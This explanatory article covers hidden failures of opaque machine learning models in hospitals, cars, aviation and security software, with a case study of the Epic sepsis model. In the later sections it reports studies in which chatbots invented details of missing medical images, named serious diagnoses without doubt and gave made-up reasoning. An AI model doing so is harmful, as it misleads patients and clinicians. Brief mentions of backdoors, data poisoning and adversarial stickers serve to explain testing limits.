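# Undetected failures and exploitation of trusted machine learning models in critical systems

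## What opaque learned models are and where critical systems rely on them

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers, called parameters, to examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote down. Hospitals use learned models to pick urgent scans out of a queue, and cars use them to detect pedestrians. Scan triage and pedestrian detection are critical systems because their failure can injure people or seriously damage property, security or the environment. Most models in critical systems are opaque, meaning an engineer can print out every parameter and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

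An undetected failure is a wrong output that sets off no alarm and goes unnoticed by the people and systems acting on it. Such failures can last longer in opaque models because nobody can find the fault by reading the program. The engineering background comes largely from the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee that covers knowledge up to the end of 2024. Its main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which must be reconciled before learned models can do safety work well.

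### Fitting, testing and trusting a model

To train a model to find pedestrians in images from a car's camera, developers collect images, and people draw a box around each pedestrian. The model starts with arbitrary parameters and gives poor answers. A training algorithm measures the errors with a loss function, a formula that combines missed objects, wrong labels and misplaced boxes into a single number. It then adjusts the parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, to reduce that number. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies committee points out that even zero loss would not guarantee a correct answer on the next image from the car's camera.

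Developers therefore set aside some labelled images that they don't use for training. If the finished model gets 200 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, they estimate its error rate at 2% and expect about the same on the road. That expectation holds only if the mixture of places, weather, cameras and people on the road is the same as in the held-out images. Mathematicians can prove limits on a model's error on new inputs, but the proofs need assumptions of this sort, and real deployments break them.

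The training procedure does not specify what the model does with inputs unlike its examples. An engineer can check a conventional component against a written specification, but for a learned component, the National Academies committee argues, the training examples are the specification. They are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan. Developers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs, and they cannot assume even that for inputs outside the range of the examples. The edge of that range is also hard to locate, because images contain so many pixels that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

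Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. The training data may have come from a simulator, or may have left out some of the conditions for which a system is approved, such as certain roads, weather, patients or equipment. The mix of cases can also change. Training lowers the average error partly by allowing mistakes on rare cases, so errors increase where those cases are common. The committee's example is an imaging model built at a university hospital and then moved to a hospital that treats mostly military veterans or rural patients.

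A model can also do well on held-out examples by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background to identify bears. Held-out photographs from the same collection would also show bears in snow, so relying on snow would improve the system's test score.

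Even models that test well fall far short of the reliability safety engineers require. The National Academies committee compares 97.0% accuracy, its figure for the best model on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with a common requirement of one error in a billion. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since safety standards usually count failures per hour of operation, not per image, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The committee concludes that better models alone cannot close the gap, and that engineers must build systems that stay safe when the model is wrong, which requires something in the system to catch the error.

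### What opacity means

Even very small models can be opaque. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny neural networks whose parameters anyone can download. One of them has 432 parameters, few enough to print on a page or two. It takes in ten numbers one at a time, updating 16 running values at each step, and outputs the position of the second-largest number. Sixteen of the parameters control how each new number enters the running values, 256 control how those values affect one another at each step, and 160 turn the final values into ten scores, one for each position. The network is right on 95.3% of random inputs.

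Anyone with patience could recompute the network's answers by hand, but the printed page does not show what method it uses or which inputs make up the 4.7% it gets wrong. ARC's researchers worked out part of the method. One running value roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. They could describe five of the sixteen values in this way. Most of the other eleven had denser connections, and the researchers could not use their partial account to calculate how accurate the network should be.

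They did manage it for a network with 10 parameters that compares just two numbers. They derived its error rate from the parameters alone, and the result, about 1 in 13,000, was very close to the rate they measured. They thought they more or less understood a network with 32 parameters. ARC's standard for an explanation is strict. Looser explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced an answer, are available for much larger models and can expose some shortcuts. But engineers have no method for finding a vision model's blind spots by inspecting its parameters.

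### Measuring a detector

Since people cannot read the model, they judge it by counting its right and wrong answers. Suppose a hospital model gives each of ten patients a score between 0 and 1 for a dangerous illness, and sends an alert when the score is 0.60 or higher.

| Patient | Score | Actually ill? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.85 | no | yes |
| C | 0.77 | yes | yes |
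| D | 0.64 | no | yes |
| E | 0.51 | no | no |
| F | 0.43 | no | no |
| G | 0.38 | yes | no |
| H | 0.22 | no | no |
| I | 0.15 | no | no |
| J | 0.07 | no | no |

Suppose a model screens ten patients, three of whom are ill, and flags two of the ill patients and two of the healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is two of three, or 67%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged, is five of seven, or 71%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is two of four, or 50%.

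AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random real case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Three ill and seven healthy patients make 21 ill-healthy pairs. Of the ill patients, A scores higher than all seven healthy patients, C higher than six and G higher than three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

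Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the illness is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, if only 21 of 2,100 patients were ill, the model would flag 14 ill patients and 594 healthy ones, and only 2.3% of its alerts would be correct. The AUROC could stay the same. AUROC also does not depend on the hospital's alert threshold, so a doctor cannot tell from a good AUROC how many ill patients the alerts will miss.

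False alarms are also easier to notice than missed illnesses. A nurse checks on patients B and D and may find that nothing is wrong. No alarm prompts a nurse to check on patient G, so that failure goes undetected unless someone notices the illness another way.

### Who acts on the output

In hospitals, a clinician usually decides how to act on a model's output. Viz.ai's stroke software checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery and notifies a specialist, who decides what to do. If it misses a blockage, the scan stays in the normal queue. AI Health Global, a website that tracks such tools, lists the software as the first for AI triage to get through the US Food and Drug Administration's route for new kinds of device, which it did in 2018. Other hospital models warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

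The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of these, 1,376 took the streamlined 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, a weaker standard than proof of benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had evaluated only 3 of 1,357 devices for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission.

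In cars, how much the driver must supervise depends on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE grades from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must respond when the car signals. The National Academies committee cites Mercedes's system, then available in California and Nevada, as an example. Robotaxis operate at Level 4 with nobody at the wheel, so the model's output goes straight to the brakes and steering. Robotaxi makers have recalled their software several times.

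Aviation has moved more slowly. In October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aircraft. The closest to certification was PilotEye, a camera system that looks for other aircraft. AIN (2025) had reported that the system's developer, Daedalean, expected certification by the end of that year. According to Aerospace Testing International, PilotEye can detect a small Cessna two miles away. It shows the traffic to the pilot, who decides whether to turn. The makers plan to connect it to an autopilot eventually, so the pilot would no longer make that decision.

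Aviation already uses learned models on the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration began using its SMART platform at three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 to predict and reduce flight disruptions (AirPro News, *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace*, 2026). *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency had also used it to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship. SMART supports the people who manage traffic and does not fly aircraft, so a bad prediction would more likely cause delay than injury. European rules for AI in aviation were still a proposal in September 2026 (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). The maker of one cockpit assistant described in the same article stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

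Security software often acts without human approval. Microsoft's Defender antivirus, which comes with Windows, uses learned models among other methods to judge unfamiliar files, and it can block a file before anyone has looked at it. If it wrongly passes a malicious file, the user opens it as usual. For physical security, the National Academies committee lists threat detection that leads to the dispatch of officers as a potential use, not as a system it examined.

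### Accidents and attacks

Some failures are accidental. A model's accuracy can drop when an inexperienced operator produces a noisy ultrasound image or a hospital buys a scanner from a different manufacturer. The National Academies committee cites pneumonia and retinal-disease models that did poorly on data from other hospitals or devices.

Attackers cause other failures deliberately. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output. In 2018 researchers put stickers on stop signs, and a vision model classified them as speed limit signs. An attacker may instead tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning, or feed false signals to a sensor. Defences against altered images have improved, but the National Academies committee found that the best models had not got much beyond 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard test of these defences.

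If a model fails on one image in a thousand and the images arrive by chance, a hospital or carmaker can estimate how often to expect failures. But a low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for an image the model gets wrong and uses it again. Accidental failures and attacks can also be hard to tell apart afterwards, because a missed stop sign looks much the same in a log whether glare or a sticker caused it.

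### Five points at which a failure could be caught

Accidental or deliberate, a wrong output can come to light at any of five points.

1. Testing before use. A separate team can try the model on fresh examples, change the backgrounds to expose shortcuts, and attack it with altered inputs. This finds only the failures that the test examples provoke. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only with a particular trigger pattern, will pass any test that lacks the pattern.

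2. The model's own confidence. Many models attach a confidence score to each output to express how likely it is to be right. The scores are well calibrated if answers given with 99% confidence turn out right 99% of the time. A car could then slow down whenever confidence fell. But developers calibrate the scores on data too, and distribution shift can spoil them along with the answers.

3. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs while the system is in use. The National Academies committee wants every learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and wants the system to recognise when it has left its operating conditions. These detectors are often learned models themselves and make their own mistakes. Developers estimate how often by testing them on unfamiliar inputs they already know about, and they cannot check before deployment that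 future surprises will be similar.

4. A human. A driver, doctor or pilot can overrule the model, provided they have time and some independent view of the facts. The National Academies committee cites research on robot supervision in which human monitoring broke down as the tasks grew more complex and the robots more numerous.

5. Later records. Crash reports, patient outcomes and security logs come too late for the first victim but may protect the next. The National Academies committee recommends that an independent body analyse incidents, near misses included. Since 2021 US regulators have required self-driving companies to report crashes, and the committee counted more than 3,000 reports. A crash is hard to overlook. A stroke that the software missed may go into the patient's notes as a stroke that someone treated late, with no mention of the software.

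## How a model can be wrong without any sign of error

When a conventional program meets an input it cannot handle, it often stops or returns an error code. A learned model nearly always returns an answer, and a wrong answer has the same format as a correct one and often a high confidence score. The answer may be wrong because the data has changed since training, because the model is using a shortcut, or because it is one of many models that pass the same test but behave differently in use. A single failure can involve all of these causes.

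### Confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs

Many models that choose between a fixed set of answers compute their confidence scores with a formula called softmax. The model first gives each possible answer a raw score z, which can be any number, positive or negative. With K possible answers, the confidence in answer i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where exp(z) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, which is always positive. The bottom of the fraction is the sum of all the tops, so the K confidence scores add up to exactly 1 for any input.

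Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used softmax in a model that identified which of three hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. Suppose such a model gives an X-ray raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax takes the exponential of each score (54.6, 2.7 and 1) and divides it by their sum, which gives confidence scores of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the X-ray came from a fourth hospital, all three answers are wrong, but softmax still divides 100% among them. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 93.6%. A model can therefore report high confidence in an answer with a low raw score if the other scores are lower still.

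A yes-or-no model has the same problem, since its scores for "ill" and "not ill" also add up to 1. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) reports finding an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases in a public collection of chest X-rays. A pneumonia model would give that skull a probability of pneumonia. Developers can add a "none of these" answer, but then need training examples of everything that might belong there.

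Engineers usually judge confidence scores by their calibration, which means that at each confidence level, the share of correct predictions should match the stated confidence. Because calibration is an average, it can hide a group of cases where the model does badly. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 1,000 cases, 100 of which come from a new scanner. If it gets all 100 of those wrong and the other 900 right, its scores are still calibrated, because 90% of its predictions are correct.

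| Source of images | Cases | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanners | 900 | 90% | 855 | 95% |
| New scanner | 100 | 90% | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 cases, yet it is wrong on 55 of the 100 images from the new scanner. Sending low-confidence cases to a doctor would not help, because every case has the same confidence score. The hospital would find the problem only by checking the model's results against the correct answers separately for each scanner.

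In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call an error silent when the model is wrong but its confidence score is high. They point out that even a perfectly calibrated model can make many silent errors, and none of the confidence measures they tested reliably prevented them.

### Distribution shift

The new scanner is an example of what Bungert and colleagues call an acquisition shift, a change in where or how the images are made. They also describe shifts caused by image corruption, such as blur or altered brightness, and by disease variants missing from the training data. In one experiment, they trained a skin-lesion model without images from one New York cancer centre, then tested it on that centre's images. Some of the malignant lesions there were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, so they looked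 more like benign ones. The model misclassified some of them with high confidence.

A model can also lose accuracy at the institution that built it. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two groups of patients from the same institution. The AUROC was 0.76 for the group that supplied the training data, which ran to February 2021, and 0.67 for a group that ran to January 2022. In computer security, the data shift constantly because attackers keep changing their malware.

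A small change in a model's environment can make it perform much worse. The National Academies committee describes a learned drone controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

A change in how common a disease is can make a model's predicted probabilities badly wrong even when the model still ranks patients fairly well. Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. The NIH model's AUROC fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and the Mount Sinai model's fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. Calibration deteriorated much more. The calibration slope should be 1, meaning that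 the observed rate of disease rises by ten percentage points when the predicted probability rises by ten. It was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images.

Neither model did significantly worse on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

### Shortcuts

Zech and colleagues also trained a detector on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together. Its AUROC on held-out images from both was 0.931, which looked like a large improvement, but it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score could exceed both because AUROC compares ill patients with healthy ones, and over 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai while about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A model could therefore rank most pairs correctly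 just by recognising the hospital. The researchers ranked the images by hospital alone, without looking at them, and got an AUROC of 0.861. On the Indiana images, the combined detector scored 0.815.

A separate model correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue it used was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

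To test whether differences in disease rates encouraged the shortcut, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the detector scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so the version with the higher test score did worse at the new hospital. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, where patients and labelling methods also differed between hospitals.

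Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a model could always tell whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

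COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. Many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt detectors of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). One training set combined 408 COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites with 112,120 images from the NIH. The other took both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain, which the team expected to leave less room for shortcuts. Both detectors had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from their own sources, but 0.70 and 0.76 when each was tested on the other's images.

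The team then made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The swap cut the model's odds of COVID-19 for the COVID-19 image by a factor of about 280, much more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

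Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either was linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, part of a model's score at the new hospital would still come from the shortcut. The team concluded that signs of disease in the lungs accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. One published model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

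Some shortcuts work at almost every hospital but fail for the patients who most need help. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a detector can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Untreated patients, for whom an alert is most useful, have no drain.

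*RoentMod* (2025) proposes that training one model to predict many diagnoses at once may also encourage shortcuts, because the model can then use a sign of one disease to predict another. This cannot be the whole explanation, since DeGrave's team tried a single-diagnosis model and it did no better at new hospitals.

### Underspecification

A developer who runs the same training program twice gets two different models, because the starting parameters are arbitrary and the examples usually come in random order. DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models for this reason, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

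*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose every patient with a collapsed lung in a data set has a drain, and nobody else does. A model that detects the collapsed lung and a model that detects the drain will get the same test score, and nothing in the data favours one over the other, so chance may decide which one the developer gets. In Zech's combined detector, by contrast, using the hospital raised the test score, so training favoured it.

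D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary score gave almost no indication of which copies would do well on the pixelated images. The variation depended on the type of change, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Larger models trained on far more data were more accurate but had the same weakness. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with reduced contrast.

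The team repeated the experiment with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, testing them on images from four camera types in the training data and one that was not. AUROC varied more between copies on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Its accuracy for particular skin types varied between copies, but chance could explain the variation for most types.

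A hospital that tests one version of a model and later installs a retrained one cannot assume that the new version will behave the same way, even if the developer reports the same score for both.

### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Developers now often adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of data, to a particular task. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured whether ten such models grouped tissue images more by biology or by the medical centre that prepared them. Biology outweighed the medical centre in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse it with other tissue from the same centre.

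*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), so scale seems to help. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (July 2026) still reported that no model was robust across all images.

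*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without that information affecting its diagnoses. The review describes an experiment in which a researcher removed most of the hospital information from one pathology model's features. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so for that model and task, most of the disease signal did not depend on hospital information. But hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, so removing this information can remove something medically useful.

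Results for chest X-rays are mixed. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and reports. The classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 0.839 to 0.905, but all were poorly calibrated to some degree. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC was only slightly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812). That comparison is uncertain because three of the five "no drain" images the team inspected did show a drain.

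General-purpose chatbots can now read medical images, and researchers have tested them by taking the images away. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which at least lets the user see that something is wrong. In another test, the researchers changed the image in 40 questions so that a different option became correct, and GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to read.

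In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without expressing any doubt. When asked for diagnoses without an image, Google's Gemini 3 Pro often named serious conditions, including melanoma and heart attacks. A patient whose photograph fails to upload may therefore still get a diagnosis.

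The same team trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray question set with the images removed. It beat every leading image model on the held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This mainly shows that the questions gave away their answers. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar clues in six medical question sets. Openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the images and 54.0% without. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the researchers edited questions whose right answer was noticeably the longest. They caution that models may still use images when given them.

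OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Gu's and Asadi's teams tested. In *ClinEdge*, a more recent study, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases. Doctors who graded the answers found that the wrong ones were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. The results suggest that newer systems still make such errors. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary practice, because the cases were deliberately unusual and a company helped run the study.

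### Interpretable models and explanations

Some researchers argue that critical systems should not use opaque models at all. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known statement of this view. It calls for models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. A doctor reading such a model would see at once if it gave points for a chest drain.

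Rudin argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, although many people believe they must be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a three-rule model based on age and past crimes was just as accurate. If each of 130 inputs had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data, but understanding the model helped her team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions by much more.

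Rudin also criticizes keeping the opaque model and adding a second method to explain it. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original model. If it matches 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong. Saliency maps also show only which parts of an image a model uses, not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a dog picture's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute".

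A model's written explanations can also mislead. Gu and colleagues found models giving correct answers with invented reasoning, and Asadi's text-only model wrote explanations of X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from those of models that were given the images. A doctor who reads a convincing explanation may be less likely to check the image.

The main objection to Rudin's position concerns images and sound, where individual pixels or samples have no meaning. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she believes developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. She also accepts that some applications may need an opaque model, but says she has not found such a case. Her case is therefore strongest for risk scores based on patient records and weaker for pedestrian detection or scan reading.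 Simplifying a model is not enough by itself. DeGrave's team tried a smaller network and a simple formula applied to features from a large network, and both lost as much accuracy at new hospitals as the original. Neither was interpretable in Rudin's sense, since the features were opaque.

DeGrave and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Rudin's about explanation tools, and want developers to use them before any medical model reaches patients. Saliency maps led them to the left-right markers, and they confirmed the finding by editing the images. Such checks make an explanation much more believable, but they test only the features that somebody thinks to change. Understanding a model also does not make it safe. The National Academies committee notes that a robot can operate unsafely even when engineers can extract understandable behaviour from its learned controller.

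## How evaluation hid the errors of a hospital sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was close to the kind of model Rudin recommends. It multiplied each item of patient data by a fitted weight, added up the results and converted the total into a risk score from 0 to 100, a method called logistic regression. Anyone with the list of weights could have seen how much an order for antibiotics changed the score. But the model was proprietary, so outsiders had to judge it by its performance, and their findings depended heavily on which scores they counted.

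Its maker, Epic Systems, sells medical record software that covers 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive (cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Epic fitted the model to records from three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals came to use it. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software recalculates each patient's score from vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other entries in the record. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts staff. The alert is meant to come before staff would recognise the sepsis themselves, because early treatment saves lives.

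### Version 1 and the doctors' own suspicions

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes an early outside test by a team that included an Epic employee. Across 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals, the model's AUROC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had taken blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The delay may have been partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

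In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a much larger test, covering 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model's AUROC was 0.63. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not already received timely antibiotics.

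In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, but he did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis.

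Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which could make the model look better than it was. Suppose a patient develops a fever at noon, and a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 12:30. At 12:45 the software recalculates the score with the antibiotic order included, and the score crosses the alert threshold. By 3:00 the patient's organs have deteriorated enough for the patient to meet a formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares the alert with the 3:00 diagnosis will credit the model with more than two hours' warning, although the doctor learned nothing from the alert. As with the chest-drain shortcut, the model detects the treatment instead of the disease.

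*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The study calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
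|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Leaked suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the model also has less information about a patient early in a stay. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the Epic model's drop may therefore come from having less data early on. The researchers suspect that the antibiotic inputs account for some of the rest, but proving it would require retraining the model without them.

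Results from Texas also suggest that version 1 alerted late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. Sensitivity was 14.7% when sepsis had to begin within six hours of the alert, and about 42% when any alert during the stay counted. The median warning time was zero minutes.

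### Version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released version 2 in 2022 and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can tune the model using data from their own past patients.

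In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems. Epic told them that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. For each health system, the researchers found the score threshold at which version 2 would detect 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results.

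| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Version 2 also depended much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

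The thresholds show that the same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the software would not warn staff that the threshold was wrong. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also raise more false alarms.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%.

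### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes may produce hundreds for one patient, and researchers have to decide how to turn them into a single measure of performance. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. It covers 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. Tufts used version 2 without local tuning and did not show the scores to staff.

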